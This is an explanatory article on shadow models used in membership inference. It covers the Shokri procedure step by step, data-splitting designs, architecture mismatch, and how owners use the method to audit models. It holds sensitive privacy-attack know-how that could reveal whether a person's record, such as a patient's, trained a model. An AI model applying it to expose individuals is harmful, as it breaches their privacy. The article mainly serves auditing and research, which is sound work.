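# Shadow models: training stand-ins to predict how a hidden model behaves

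## What a shadow model is and who trains one

A shadow model is a machine-learning model that someone trains as a stand-in for another model that they can query but not inspect. Many companies offer online services that take a record from a user and return a prediction, usually with a probability for each possible answer, but keep the model's parameters and training data private. An outsider may still want to learn something about the model, most often whether a particular record was in its training data. Models tend to be more confident about records from their training data, but a single probability is hard to interpret. A value of 0.97 may come from a training record or from a new record that is easy to classify. The outsider can learn more by training similar models on their own data. Because they know which records went into those models, they can measure how the outputs differ between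 training records and new ones, then look for the same difference in the hidden model's outputs.

The hidden model, which most papers call the "target model", is the one whose behaviour the shadow models are used to predict. The shadow pool is the data from which the shadow models' training sets are drawn. Shadow models are also called reference models; *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) uses both terms. Suppose a hospital has trained a classifier on 10,000 patient records, and a stranger holds 50,000 similar records from elsewhere. The hospital's classifier is the hidden model and the 50,000 records are the shadow pool. If the stranger draws 20 random sets of 10,000 records from the pool and trains a classifier on each, those 20 classifiers are the shadow models. For any one record in the pool, about four of them will have trained on it (its IN shadows) and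 about sixteen will not (its OUT shadows).

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces the idea to Homer and colleagues, who showed in 2008 that published statistics about a genetic data set can reveal whether a particular person's genome is in it.

### Outsiders, owners and buyers

In most papers, the person training shadow models is an outsider. *Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning as a Service* (Truex, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes a cancer treatment centre that trains a model on its patients' records and lets the public enter health details and receive a forecast. Bob, who is considering Alice for a job, enters her details, infers from the output that she has been a patient there, and hires someone he expects to cost him less in healthcare. Bob doesn't have the centre's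 list of patients, and his shadow models would stand in for the centre's model. He must already have Alice's health details to run the query, but he learns that her record was in the centre's data, which is sensitive in itself because the centre treats cancer.

A model's owner has its parameters and training data but doesn't know who will attack it or how well. So the owner trains shadow models as an outside attacker would, uses them to guess which records were in the model's training data, and checks every guess against the real list, which an outsider couldn't do. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, called membership inference by far the most common technique for auditing machine-learning models.

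In Britain, this kind of audit is used in Trusted Research Environments, secure facilities where approved researchers analyse personal data such as health records. A trained model taken out of one may contain traces of patients' data. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) presented SACRO-ML, a set of tools that simulate attacks on a model before its release. The example code on PyPI's *SACRO-ML* page (September 2026 version) fits a classifier to a breast-cancer data set and attacks it with 100 shadow models. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends adversarial testing before release, among other practices, to these facilities.

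An audit like this can prove that a model leaks, but it can't prove that a model is private, because a different attack might succeed where this one failed. Carlini and colleagues warned that some training methods might have a reputation for privacy because earlier attacks were weak.

A buyer has a different problem, which is finding out whether someone has tampered with a supplied model. Many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and have little or no view of how the supplier trained them, as Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme. An attacker may have planted a trojan, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input. In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) describe a traffic-sign classifier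 that works normally until someone puts a particular sticker on a stop sign, which it then classifies as a speed limit. Ordinary testing will not catch a trojan, and the buyer may hold the whole model and still not know whether anyone tampered with it, who did, or what trigger they chose. To screen the model with shadows, the buyer trains some clean ones and some with trojans planted on purpose, as examples of what the supplied model would be like with and without a trojan.

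Researchers also train stand-ins to predict whether adversarial inputs, altered slightly to cause a mistake, will work on a hidden model as well.

### Counting the errors

Most of these uses end in a yes-or-no guess, and two rates measure how accurate those guesses are. The true positive rate is the share of positives that a test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of negatives that it flags by mistake. For example, if a test flags 300 of 1,000 records that were in the hidden model's training data (members) and 10 of 1,000 that were not, its true positive rate is 30% and its false positive rate is 1%.

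Most tests produce a score, and the tester chooses the threshold above which a score counts as a yes. Lowering the threshold raises both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. Plotting one rate against the other at every threshold gives a curve. The area under that curve, the AUC, summarizes the test in one number, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. The AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. For example, if three members score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three non-members score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, the member scores higher in seven of the nine possible member and non-member pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

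Average accuracy can hide whether an attack reliably identifies anyone. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. Attack A identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while Attack B is right 50.05% of the time for any user. Both have the same average accuracy, but A seriously breaches some people's privacy and B is useless. The problem also arises with real attacks. On an image classifier with 92% test accuracy, one attack guessed "member" whenever the model gave the correct answer a high enough probability. It was right 60% of the time, but when the threshold was strict enough to hold the false positive rate to 0.1%, it found no members. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate.

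### Shadow training, step by step

The idea of learning about a model by training others like it is older than the term "shadow model". Ateniese, Felici and colleagues used it in *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (2013) for property inference, the attempt to learn a fact about a training set as a whole, such as whether most of the voices used to train a speech recogniser belonged to women. They trained many classifiers on data sets with and without the property, then trained another classifier to tell the two groups apart by their parameters. This attack required full access to the target model.

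Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, a preprint that appeared as a conference paper the following year, did away with that requirement and introduced the term "shadow model". Their procedure needs only queries:

1. Assemble a shadow pool that resembles the hidden model's training data. Shokri and colleagues assume that the two share no records, which is the hardest case for the attacker. For each shadow, draw a training set and an equally large test set that do not overlap. Different shadows may share records.
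2. Train k shadow models, in a way as close as possible to the training of the hidden model.
3. Query each shadow with its own training set and label the outputs "in". Query it with its test set and label the outputs "out". Each query yields one row, consisting of the record's true class, the full list of probabilities that the shadow returned, and the label.
4. Sort the rows by true class, and for each class train a classifier that predicts "in" or "out" from the probabilities. One classifier per class works better than a single one, because the pattern of probabilities depends heavily on the true class.
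5. Send the record in question to the hidden model, and pass the probabilities that come back to the classifier for that record's class. Its output is the estimated chance that the record was in the training data.

Shokri and colleagues trained between 10 and 100 shadow models for each data set, though NIST mentions thousands in its account of the technique.

### Results on Google's and Amazon's services

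Shokri and colleagues ran their main experiments on two commercial services of the time, Google Prediction API and Amazon ML. Each service trained models on customers' uploaded data without disclosing the learning algorithm or architecture, so the researchers used the same service to train both the target model and its shadow models.

The largest leak came from a data set of 197,324 shopping histories. Each recorded which of 600 products a customer had bought, and the task was to sort customers into 100 shopping styles. The hidden model trained on 10,000 of the records. Setting aside another 10,000 to test it left about 177,000 for the 20 shadows, which needed 20,000 each, so they had to share records. Each shadow supplied 10,000 "in" rows and 10,000 "out" rows, for a total of 400,000, or about 4,000 for each of the 100 classifiers.

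The paper's introduction gives the attack's median accuracy as 94% against Google's model and 74% against Amazon's in its default configuration. In the detailed results, these numbers are precision (the share of records flagged as members that really were members), and the median is over the 100 classes. Half of the test records were members, so guessing would score 50%. The attack also flagged nearly every member.

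Precision depends on that half-and-half mix. Pooled over all classes, the attack on Google's model had a precision of 0.935 and a true positive rate of 0.994, which implies a false positive rate of about 7%. If Bob applied the same test to 10,000 job applicants, 100 of whom were in the training data, he would flag about 99 of those 100 and about 680 people who were not in it. Only one in eight of the people he flagged would be in the training data.

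Results on other data sets, all against models trained by Google, varied widely:

| Hidden model's task | Shadows | Accuracy on its training data | Accuracy on new data | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 (2 classes) | 20 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.503 |
| Handwritten digits (10) | 50 | 0.984 | 0.928 | 0.517 |
| Shopping styles (2) | 20 | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.505 |
| Shopping styles (10) | 20 | 0.999 | 0.866 | 0.550 |
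| Shopping styles (20) | 20 | 1.000 | 0.781 | 0.590 |
| Shopping styles (50) | 20 | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.860 |
| Shopping styles (100) | 20 | 0.999 | 0.659 | 0.935 |
| Places visited (30) | 60 | 1.000 | 0.673 | 0.678 |
| Hospital procedures (100) | 10 | 0.668 | 0.517 | 0.657 |

The attack did no better than chance when the hidden model performed about as well on new data as on its training data. It worked best when the gap between the two was wide and there were many classes. A wide gap is a sign of overfitting, which means the model has fitted the particular records in its training set more than the general pattern. But overfitting does not fully explain how much a model leaks. With a longer training setting, Amazon's shopping model had an accuracy of 1.00 on its training data and 0.504 on new data, a wider gap than Google's 0.999 and 0.656. It still leaked less, with a median attack precision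 of 0.84.

Shokri and colleagues also tried the attack without any real data for the shadows. One version started from a random record, changed a few entries at a time, and kept each change that did not lower the hidden model's confidence in a chosen class, until the confidence was high enough to accept the record as a plausible imitation. Each imitation took 156 queries on average. With eight shadows trained on 30,000 of these records, the attack had a precision of 0.896, which is the 90% that the introduction reports for synthetic data, but it caught only 53% of the members. In the second version, they knew how common each purchase was in the population and drew each entry independently at that rate. Precision fell to 0.795, but the attack caught 99% of the members. On the balanced test set, the second version was right about 87% of the time and the first about 73%. An attacker who cares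 most about avoiding false positives would still prefer the first, because its false positive rate was about 6%, compared with 26% for the second.

These results are a decade old, and the hidden models were weak by later standards. In the same paper, Shokri and colleagues attacked image classifiers of their own, one for 10 kinds of object and one for 100. These were only 60% and 20% accurate on new images. To compare the attack with their own likelihood-ratio method, Carlini and colleagues re-ran it on far better classifiers for the same two image collections. It found 0.3% and 1.6% of the members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, even though they used 256 shadows and let the shadows' training data overlap with the hidden model's, both of which should help the attack. Shadow training in its original form can show that an overfitted model leaks, but it is poor at identifying individual members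 with confidence.

### Why the shadows have to resemble the hidden model

The classifier in step 4 learns to separate "in" from "out" using only the shadows' outputs, not the hidden model's. For example, the shadows might typically give the right answer a probability of 0.99 for training records and 0.90 for new ones, so the classifier sets its threshold near 0.95. If the hidden model was trained with stronger protection against overfitting and gives 0.85 and 0.70, the classifier will label every record "out", even though the gap between training records and new ones is larger than in the shadows.

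Shokri and colleagues assume that similar models trained on similar data with the same service behave similarly, and they say their experiments support this. Some of those experiments tested the assumption with less similar data. When they replaced 10% of the entries in the shadows' training data for the places-visited task with random values, the attack's precision fell only from 0.678 to 0.666, and at 20% it fell to 0.613. *Order of Magnitude Speedups for LLM Membership Inference* (2024) sets a stricter requirement, arguing that methods of this kind require knowing the architecture and training process to replicate the whole pipeline. Truex and colleagues disagree. In five of their seven data sets, the most accurate attack used shadows of a different type from the hidden model.

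Shokri and colleagues trained their shadow models with the same service that had trained the hidden model, which gave them a close match without knowing its design. If a model's maker sells no such service, whoever trains the shadows has to guess which data, architecture and training settings to use.

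## Splitting the data between the hidden model and its shadows

The choice of which records each shadow model trains on determines how large the shadows' training sets are, how closely those sets resemble the hidden model's, and how many IN and OUT shadows each record has.

### Two meanings of "disjoint"

Papers often describe a split as "disjoint", which can mean either that the shadows share no records with the hidden model or that they share none with one another. Neither condition implies the other. Suppose the hidden model trained on records 1 to 10,000 of a collection of 60,000. If twenty shadows each take a random 10,000 of the other 50,000 records, they share none with the hidden model but overlap with one another. If five shadows instead divide records 1 to 50,000 equally, they don't overlap with one another, but one of them may have exactly the hidden model's training set.

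Shokri and colleagues kept the shadows' data separate from the hidden model's but let different shadows share records. The shopping experiment had too few records to avoid reuse. The shortage was worse in the places-visited task, where each of the 60 shadows needed 2,400 profiles for training and testing. Fewer than 4,000 were available to the shadows, so each profile had to be used in dozens of them.

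Later papers do not always split the data the way the original did. In *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) re-ran the attack with separate data for each shadow, which is stricter. Two papers can therefore report results for "the Shokri attack" based on quite different splits.

### One shard for each shadow

The simplest design cuts the pool into equal pieces, or shards, and trains one shadow on each. No record serves twice, so each shadow is a separate piece of evidence. The price is the size of the training sets. Take a pool of 50,000 records and a hidden model that trained on 25,000:

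| Design | Records per shadow | IN shadows for a given record | OUT shadows | Records that two shadows share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 shards | 5,000 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 10 random halves | 25,000 | 5 on average | 5 on average | about 12,500 |
| 256 random halves | 25,000 | 128 on average | 128 on average | about 12,500 |

With ten shards, each shadow has a fifth as much data as the hidden model, so it will overfit more. A large neural network can usually reach close to 100% accuracy on its training records, whether there are 5,000 or 25,000, but its accuracy on new records falls as the training set shrinks. The gap between the two accuracies is therefore wider for a shadow than for the hidden model.

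In Shokri and colleagues' image experiments, a larger training set reduced leakage. Their attack on a classifier for ten kinds of object had a median precision of 0.78 when the training set held 2,500 images, and 0.71 when it held 15,000. The hidden model and its shadows had training sets of matching size in those experiments. In a sharded pool only the shadows' training sets are small, which puts the threshold in the wrong place. If shadows trained on 5,000 records typically give the right answer a probability of 0.99 for training records and 0.60 for new ones, the threshold falls near 0.80. A hidden model trained on 25,000 records might give 0.98 and 0.85, both above the threshold. The test would then flag typical new records as members, whereas the misplaced threshold in the earlier example made it label every record "out".

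The numbers in Wang and colleagues' experiment were more uneven. They gave the attacker 30,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, and reserved the other 30,000 for the hidden model, which trained on half of them. Their version of Shokri's attack divided the attacker's images among ten shadows, then split each share into a training part and a held-out part. If those parts were equal, each shadow trained on 1,500 images and the hidden model on 15,000.

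Wang and colleagues left this attack out of their test of how the number of shadows matters, because adding shadows would have left less data to train each one and made them worse. They also ran each attack several times on the same hidden model with different random seeds. On every data set, the sharded attack flagged noticeably different members between runs, which they attributed to its non-overlapping training sets.

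These problems come from the size of the shards, and a big enough pool removes them. Someone with 2.5 million suitable records could train 100 shadows on disjoint shards of 25,000 records each. Each record would still have only one IN shadow, and a single measurement can't show how much the output on that record varies between models.

### Random halves of a common pool

Carlini and colleagues wanted many IN and many OUT shadows for every record, because their attack compares the hidden model's behavior on a record with the shadows' behavior on that same record. Training 128 IN shadows separately for each of 50,000 records would take 6.4 million models. They instead trained N shadows on random subsets of the pool, chosen so that each record was in exactly half of the subsets, and used the same N shadows for every record. They set N to 256 for most data sets and to 64 for ImageNet, a much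 larger image collection.

Drawing each half independently does not quite achieve this balance. With ten shadows, a given record has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being left out of all ten halves, so about 49 of the 50,000 records would have no IN shadow, and about as many would have no OUT shadow. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) avoids this by training the shadows in pairs, one on a random half of the records and the other on the rest, so that every record is in exactly one shadow of each pair.

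Random halves also reduce the computation needed to test an attack. The tester knows every shadow's training set, so any shadow can stand in for the hidden model while the rest act as its shadows. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and colleagues (2026) trained 256 models, with each record in the training sets of exactly 128, then attacked each model in turn.

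The design makes the generous assumption that whoever trains the shadows has the hidden model's training data. In Carlini and colleagues' main experiments, the hidden model trained on half of the same pool, so roughly half of its records were also in any given shadow's training set. An owner auditing a model has its training data and can put it in the pool, but an outsider generally doesn't. A record outside the pool has only OUT shadows, unless the outsider adds the record and trains more models.

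Training each shadow on half the data is also a mistake when the hidden model trained on nearly all of it. Carlini and colleagues attacked classifiers that someone else had trained on 50,000 of CIFAR-10's 60,000 images. Halves would have given each shadow only 30,000 images, so they drew 50,000 at random for each of 256 shadows. This left each image with an average of 213 IN shadows and 43 OUT shadows. They accepted the uneven counts to match the hidden models' training size. That seems the right choice, because a shortage of OUT shadows makes the estimates noisier, but a mismatch in size makes them wrong.

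### Mixed designs

A researcher who controls the whole experiment can have many IN shadows for some records and still keep most of the hidden model's data away from the shadows. Li, Li and Ribeiro (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models*, did this with a three-part split:

1. An evaluation set of 5,000 records, the only ones whose membership the attacks try to infer.
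2. A reserve for the hidden model.
3. A separate reserve for the shadows.

The hidden model trained on a random half of the evaluation set plus records from its own reserve. Each of the 50 shadows trained on its own random half plus records from a separate reserve for the shadows. Each image classifier trained on 2,500 images from the evaluation set and 7,500 from a reserve, so the shadows saw none of the reserve images that made up three quarters of the hidden model's training data. For a shopping data set, where the hidden model trained on 20,000 records, the unseen share was seven eighths. Each evaluation record still had about 25 shadows that trained on it (IN) and 25 that did not (OUT).

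The three-part split was meant to reduce the number of models that had to be trained. One of the attacks under study needs k models trained without a record and another k trained on the same sets plus that record. With k at 25, adding each of 5,000 records separately would take 125,025 models, while the three-part split takes 50.

Every record reserved for the shadows is one the hidden model can't learn from. Li and colleagues point out that researchers in this field usually train the hidden model on a fraction of the available data, partly to leave some for the shadows, and that a model becomes less vulnerable as its training set grows. Their own classifiers for CIFAR-100, a similar image collection with 100 classes, averaged only 36.6% accuracy on new images. Experiments that hold back this much data will tend to overstate how much a model trained on all of it would leak.

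The fully separate version is still in use. Kolomyaki, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks under Gaussian Input Masking*, wanted to know whether multiplying a model's training inputs by random noise makes it leak less. They shuffled CIFAR-10 and cut it into four sets of 10,520 images with nothing in common:

| Set | Use |
|---|---|
| Target train | trains the hidden model; its images are the members |
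| Target test | supplies non-members to test the attack on |
| Shadow train | trains the shadow |
| Shadow test | supplies the "out" examples for the attack's classifier |

The four sets use 42,080 of the 60,000 images. The shadow and the hidden model have equal amounts of data from the same source, and it is clear which images each was trained on. After 120 rounds of training, the attack reached an AUC of 0.782 against an unprotected model. With the strongest noise, the AUC fell to 0.543, close to random guessing.

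This split is a fair test of this particular attack but a weak test of privacy. No shadow trains on any of the images under test, so the attack must apply the same rule to all of them and cannot allow for some images being harder than others. An owner who wants to know the worst case would do better to train each shadow on a random half of the data.

### Does it matter if the shadows see the hidden model's data?

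Shokri and colleagues expected their attack to do better if the shadows' data happened to overlap with the hidden model's. If the advantage were large, experiments on a common pool would exaggerate what an outsider could do. Carlini and colleagues tested this on CINIC-10, which combines the 60,000 CIFAR-10 images with 210,000 pictures of the same ten kinds of object from ImageNet. They trained a hidden model and 128 shadows on 50,000 images each, using only OUT shadows, in three set-ups:

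| Where the shadows' images came from | Result |
|---|---|
| All of CINIC-10, including the hidden model's training images | the baseline |
| CINIC-10 without the hidden model's training images | no change in the attack's success |
| Only the ImageNet part, with the hidden model trained on CIFAR-10 | lower true positive rate, much higher AUC |

Removing the overlap made no difference. This is reassuring about the many results from a common pool, at least for attacks that use OUT shadows. The experiment does not cover IN shadows.

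Changing the source lowered the true positive rate, as one would expect if the ImageNet shadows were poor predictors of how a CIFAR-10 model behaves. The AUC rose, which is harder to explain, and Carlini and colleagues did not explain it. Someone who looked only at the AUC would have concluded that the mismatched shadows were better.

Wang and colleagues reversed the sources, training shadows on the CIFAR-10 part and a hidden model on the ImageNet part, with 30,000 images on each side. All four of the attacks they report dropped to chance. The likelihood-ratio attack had an AUC of 0.505 and found 0.1% of the members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the same share as guessing would find. In the earlier experiment, by contrast, the AUC rose. The two experiments differ in direction, amount of data and number of shadows (128 against 20), and nobody seems to have worked out which difference is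 responsible. In both, shadows from the wrong source were worse at identifying members with few false alarms. Lacking the hidden model's own records is less of a problem for an outsider than having substitute records of a different kind.

### A different subset for every shadow

Several shadows can also train on the same subset of the data from different random starting points, but this can limit how much the extra shadows help. Bai, Ye and colleagues (2025) came across this problem in *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* while looking for ways to make shadows with less computation. They copied each trained shadow and randomly switched off some of the copy's internal connections. This doubled the number of shadows with little extra computation, but the attacks improved less than they had hoped. One suspected reason was that each copy had the same training data as its original.

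To check, they went back to shadows trained in the ordinary way and varied the number of different training subsets, sometimes making several shadows share one. The likelihood-ratio attack worked best when every shadow had its own subset. Bai and colleagues' explanation is that the shadows have to reflect the randomness in which records a model gets, as well as the randomness in training it.

When Wang and colleagues gave every run of an attack the same initial weights, the overlap between the members that different runs flagged changed by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. They concluded that most of the variation between runs came from how the data was shuffled and divided. Retraining on the same subset leaves out most of that variation, so the shadows look more alike than they should, and the attack's predictions of what an OUT model would do become overconfident.

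Distinct subsets here can overlap. Ten random halves of 50,000 records are all different, even though any two share about 12,500 records. Bai and colleagues' result is a reason to draw a new random subset for every shadow, not to cut the pool into disjoint shards.

### Classes the shadows never saw

A shadow pool can also lack a whole category of records. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (Thaker, Kale and colleagues, 2026) considers an auditor who has to find out whether a model was trained on images of child sexual abuse. The law severely restricts who may hold such images, so the auditor cannot put examples in the shadow pool. Auditors of models trained on medical or proprietary records can have the same problem.

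Thaker and colleagues trained the hidden model on half of an image collection and gave the attacker the other half with one class removed. The attacker trained 16 shadows and ran the OUT-only version of the likelihood-ratio attack on images from the missing class. The researchers repeated this for each class in CINIC-10 and each of the 20 broad categories in CIFAR-100. On the CIFAR-100 categories, the attack found an average of 1.4% of the members at a false positive rate of 1%, when guessing would find 1%. It did about as well as a crude attack that applies one threshold to all images, and often worse.

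The failure follows from how the attack uses its shadows. It tests whether the hidden model is more confident about an image than models that never trained on that image. Suppose the missing class is tigers. A classifier that never saw an example labeled "tiger" learns to give that label a probability of practically zero for any picture. Say the hidden model, which did train on tigers, gives 0.95 to a tiger from its training set and 0.70 to a new one. Both are far above the shadows' near-zero probabilities, so the attack flags both. The shadows were supposed to show how hard each image is for a model that hasn't trained on it, but their scores only reflect that they had no tigers in their training data. Raising the threshold until the attack flags only 1% of new tigers doesn't fix this, because the shadows still don't show how hard each tiger is.

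Every attack that scores a record relative to its shadows has this weakness. Thaker and colleagues also tried RMIA, a newer attack of this kind, which often did worse. They got better results from a method without shadows, which trains a single model on the classes the attacker does have. That model predicts from an image how confident the hidden model would be if it had not trained on that image. At the same false positive rate, this method found only 3.8% of the members, though for one category it found up to 11 times as many as the shadow attacks.

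Sharding can produce the same failure by accident. If 25 of the 50,000 records in a pool belong to a rare class and the pool is split randomly into ten shards, each shard has about a 7% chance of containing none of the 25. A random half of the pool has about a one in 33 million chance of containing none.

### Checking a split

Duplicate records are the easiest fault to overlook. If a record is in the hidden model's training set and a copy of it is in the shadow pool, some of the shadows that count as OUT for that record were trained on the copy. Their outputs on the record look like those of IN shadows, so the difference between the two groups shrinks and the test tends to miss a real member. Duplicates also distort the scoring, because flagging a supposed non-member counts as a false positive even if the hidden model was trained on an identical record.

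Searching for identical records finds only exact copies. Finding near-copies requires comparing each record with its closest neighbours on the other side of the split. Overlap can also come from how a data set was built. CINIC-10 contains all of CIFAR-10, so a pool drawn from it will include a CIFAR-10 model's training images unless someone filters them out by source. In the Texas hospital data that Shokri and colleagues used, each record is a hospital stay, so one patient may have several. If the question is whether a patient's data was in the training set, the data should be split by patient.

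To check for a mismatch in overfitting, the tester measures the gap between accuracy on training records and accuracy on new ones, for both the shadows and the hidden model. Li and colleagues give a formula that uses this gap to forecast the accuracy of the simplest attack, which guesses "member" whenever the model gets a record right. On an even mix of members and non-members, the attack's accuracy is (1 + g)/2, where g is the gap. On CIFAR-100, with a gap of 0.618, the formula gives 80.9%, and the attack scored 80.8%. If the shadows have a gap of 0.6 and the hidden model a gap of 0.2, the attack will be right 80% of the time on the shadows and 60% on the hidden model, so a forecast based on the shadows would be 20 percentage points too high.

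The hidden model's owner can make this comparison in full. An outsider doesn't know the hidden model's accuracy on its training data, but can test the model on labelled records from the pool and compare its accuracy with that of shadows that didn't train on those records. If the shadows do much worse, they probably have too little training data.

Shadows can match the hidden model's accuracy and still be poor stand-ins for it. Carlini and colleagues found two models with identical gaps between training and test accuracy, one of which was 100 times as vulnerable as the other. Accuracy ignores how confident the model was in each answer. Jebreel and colleagues recommend looking at the loss, which for a classifier is usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. They found that the ratio of the loss on new records to the loss on training records closely tracks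 the success of the likelihood-ratio attack. Suppose a model gets everything right, but gives the correct answer a probability of 0.999 on training records and 0.95 on new ones. Its accuracy gap is zero, but its loss is about 51 times as high on new records, and attacks exploit that difference. Shadows whose ratio is very different from the hidden model's are a poor match, even if their accuracy is the same.

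Bai and colleagues fitted a bell curve to the shadows' outputs on the shadows' own training records and measured how much it overlapped with the corresponding curve for the hidden model. The less the curves overlapped, the worse the attack did. Only the hidden model's owner can run this check, because it requires that model's training records.

The members and non-members that an attack learns from should come from the same source. *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes three shadow language models, each trained on about 1,000 texts that were separate from the evaluation data. The members came from a pool covering six kinds of text, and the non-members came from Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. With that split, a classifier could do well on the shadows partly by learning to tell the kinds of text apart instead of detecting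 membership. Training a classifier on the texts alone, without any model's outputs, can test for this problem. If it separates members from non-members better than chance, the two groups of texts differ in a way that an attack could exploit without learning anything about the model.

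## Choosing architectures and training settings

Anyone who trains shadow models has to choose an architecture (the types, number and size of a model's layers) and training settings. The owner of the hidden model can copy both. An outsider may find the architecture in a company's documentation, but rarely the settings. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* picked each hidden model by searching over two learning rates, two penalties on large parameters, three dropout rates (the share of the network that training switches off at random), four layer widths and usually seven training lengths. With seven lengths, that makes 336 combinations for a single architecture. The paper's shadows copied the winning combination, which an outsider wouldn't know.

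The outsider can guess one design and use it for every shadow, or train shadows of several designs and pool them.

### One design or several

A single shadow architecture works best if it matches the hidden model's. In *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks*, Tsiolakis, Perifanis and colleagues (2025) tested whether machine unlearning, a family of methods for removing the influence of chosen training records without retraining the model from scratch, also protects those records from membership inference. They trained 12 hidden models, from small fully connected networks to residual networks, on four data sets and gave each one five shadows of the same architecture. They then trained a random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees, to tell members from non-members by the shadows' outputs.

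Tsiolakis and colleagues give three reasons for giving shadow models the same architecture as the hidden model. First, many organisations use standard designs that an informed attacker could guess. Second, a system's security should not depend on keeping its algorithm secret, so an audit should assume the attacker knows it, which gives an upper bound on the privacy risk. Third, matching makes it easier to attribute a change in the attack's success to the unlearning. On their simplest classifier for CIFAR-10, one unlearning method cut the attack's accuracy on the forgotten images from 82.8% to 77%, while its accuracy on the remaining training images barely changed.

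The upper bound limits what this attack could find with worse-matched shadows, but a stronger attack could find more. Unlearning can also create a mismatch if the shadows have only been through ordinary training, so part of the fall to 77% could come from the difference in how the models were made. A model retrained without the forgotten images would be a better comparison.

Truex and colleagues argue for using several types of shadow model. Someone who can't see inside the hidden model has no sure way to reproduce its behaviour, and shadows of a single type may capture only one kind of behaviour. Using several types makes it more likely that some of the shadows resemble the hidden model.

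Pooling shadow models of different designs widens the spread of predictions. Suppose that, for a record they did not train on, shadows of design A give the right answer a probability of about 0.70 and shadows of design B give it about 0.95. The hidden model gives 0.94. That is strong evidence that the record was in its training data if the model has design A, but it is ordinary if the model has design B. A test that pools both designs won't flag the record, even if it is a member. A test that uses only design A would flag it, wrongly if the hidden model has design B. Pooling therefore reduces false alarms but misses more members, which is usually a good tradeoff for anyone who needs a low false positive rate.

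A middle course is to run the test separately with each design's shadows and flag a record only if every run flags it. This is about as cautious as pooling, and it also shows which results depend on the guessed design. The model's owner doesn't need any of this and should copy the real design.

### Wrong guesses on image classifiers

In 2021, Carlini and colleagues measured how much a wrong guess about the hidden model weakens an attack on CIFAR-10 classifiers. They varied one property of the hidden model at a time, along with the attacker's guess about it, and trained 64 shadow models for each attack.

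| Property | Options | Cost of a wrong guess |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Three plain convolutional networks (16, 32 or 64 filters) and three wide residual networks (width 1, 2 or 10) | Very small if the guess is a similar model |
| Optimizer, the rule for updating parameters | Stochastic gradient descent, the same with momentum, or Adam | Very small |
| Data augmentation, random changes to the training images | None; mirroring; mirroring and shifts; mirroring, shifts and cutout, which blanks out a patch | The largest of the three |

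The attack did best when the shadows had the hidden model's architecture, but against a hidden model of width 2, shadows of width 1 did almost as well as shadows of width 2. Larger models leaked more in both families. Shadows of the wrong size may therefore identify members almost as well as shadows of the right size, but still give a misleading forecast of how much the hidden model leaks, because they leak more or less than it does.

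A model trained with augmentation, which mirrors, shifts or partly blanks out each picture, overfits less. Shadows trained without augmentation will therefore be more overfitted than a hidden model trained with it. The attacker also uses the guess about augmentation to choose extra queries. If the hidden model's training included mirrored pictures, it helps to query the model with the mirrored copy of a picture as well as the original. Otherwise, the mirrored copy is a picture the model never trained on.

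With little effort, an outsider may be able to get a hint of whether the hidden model was trained on mirrored pictures by querying it with new pictures and their mirror images. A model trained with mirroring should give nearly the same probabilities for both, while the probabilities from one trained without it will probably differ more.

Carlini and colleagues also tried mismatched architectures on the CIFAR-10 classifiers trained by someone else. When the hidden model was ResNet-34, a residual network with 34 layers, shadows of the same design identified about 5% of its training images at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Shadows built as ResNet-18 or ResNet-50 identified about 4%. The hidden model had 50,000 training images, so the mismatched shadows identified about 2,000 of them, roughly 500 fewer than the matched shadows.

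That is a small loss, but the test was easy. The three designs belong to one family, and the researchers trained their shadow models with the same code used for the hidden models. An outsider would have to guess the code too. Data from the wrong source still seems to be the more serious problem, since it reduced every attack that Wang and colleagues reported to chance.

### Families with less in common

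Truex and colleagues had tried a much wider range of models three years earlier. They tested four model families, in every combination, as the hidden model, the shadow and the attack classifier, which learns to label records "in" or "out". The families were decision trees; k-nearest neighbours, which takes a vote among the most similar training records; logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the inputs; and naïve Bayes, which treats each input separately. The table gives the attack's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with logistic regression as the attack classifier, where guessing would score 50%.

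| Hidden model | Decision tree shadows | Nearest-neighbour shadows | Logistic regression shadows | Naïve Bayes shadows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | **90.4%** | 90.1% | 88.8% | 67.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 51.7% | **69.9%** | 65.3% | 55.6% |
| Logistic regression | 50.0% | 64.3% | **67.4%** | 54.5% |
| Naïve Bayes | 50.5% | 50.6% | 50.6% | **50.3%** |

The bold figures are for matched shadows, which gave the best result for the three hidden models that leaked at all, though sometimes by very little. Logistic regression shadows predicted a decision tree almost as well as decision tree shadows did, but decision tree shadows were useless for predicting a logistic regression.

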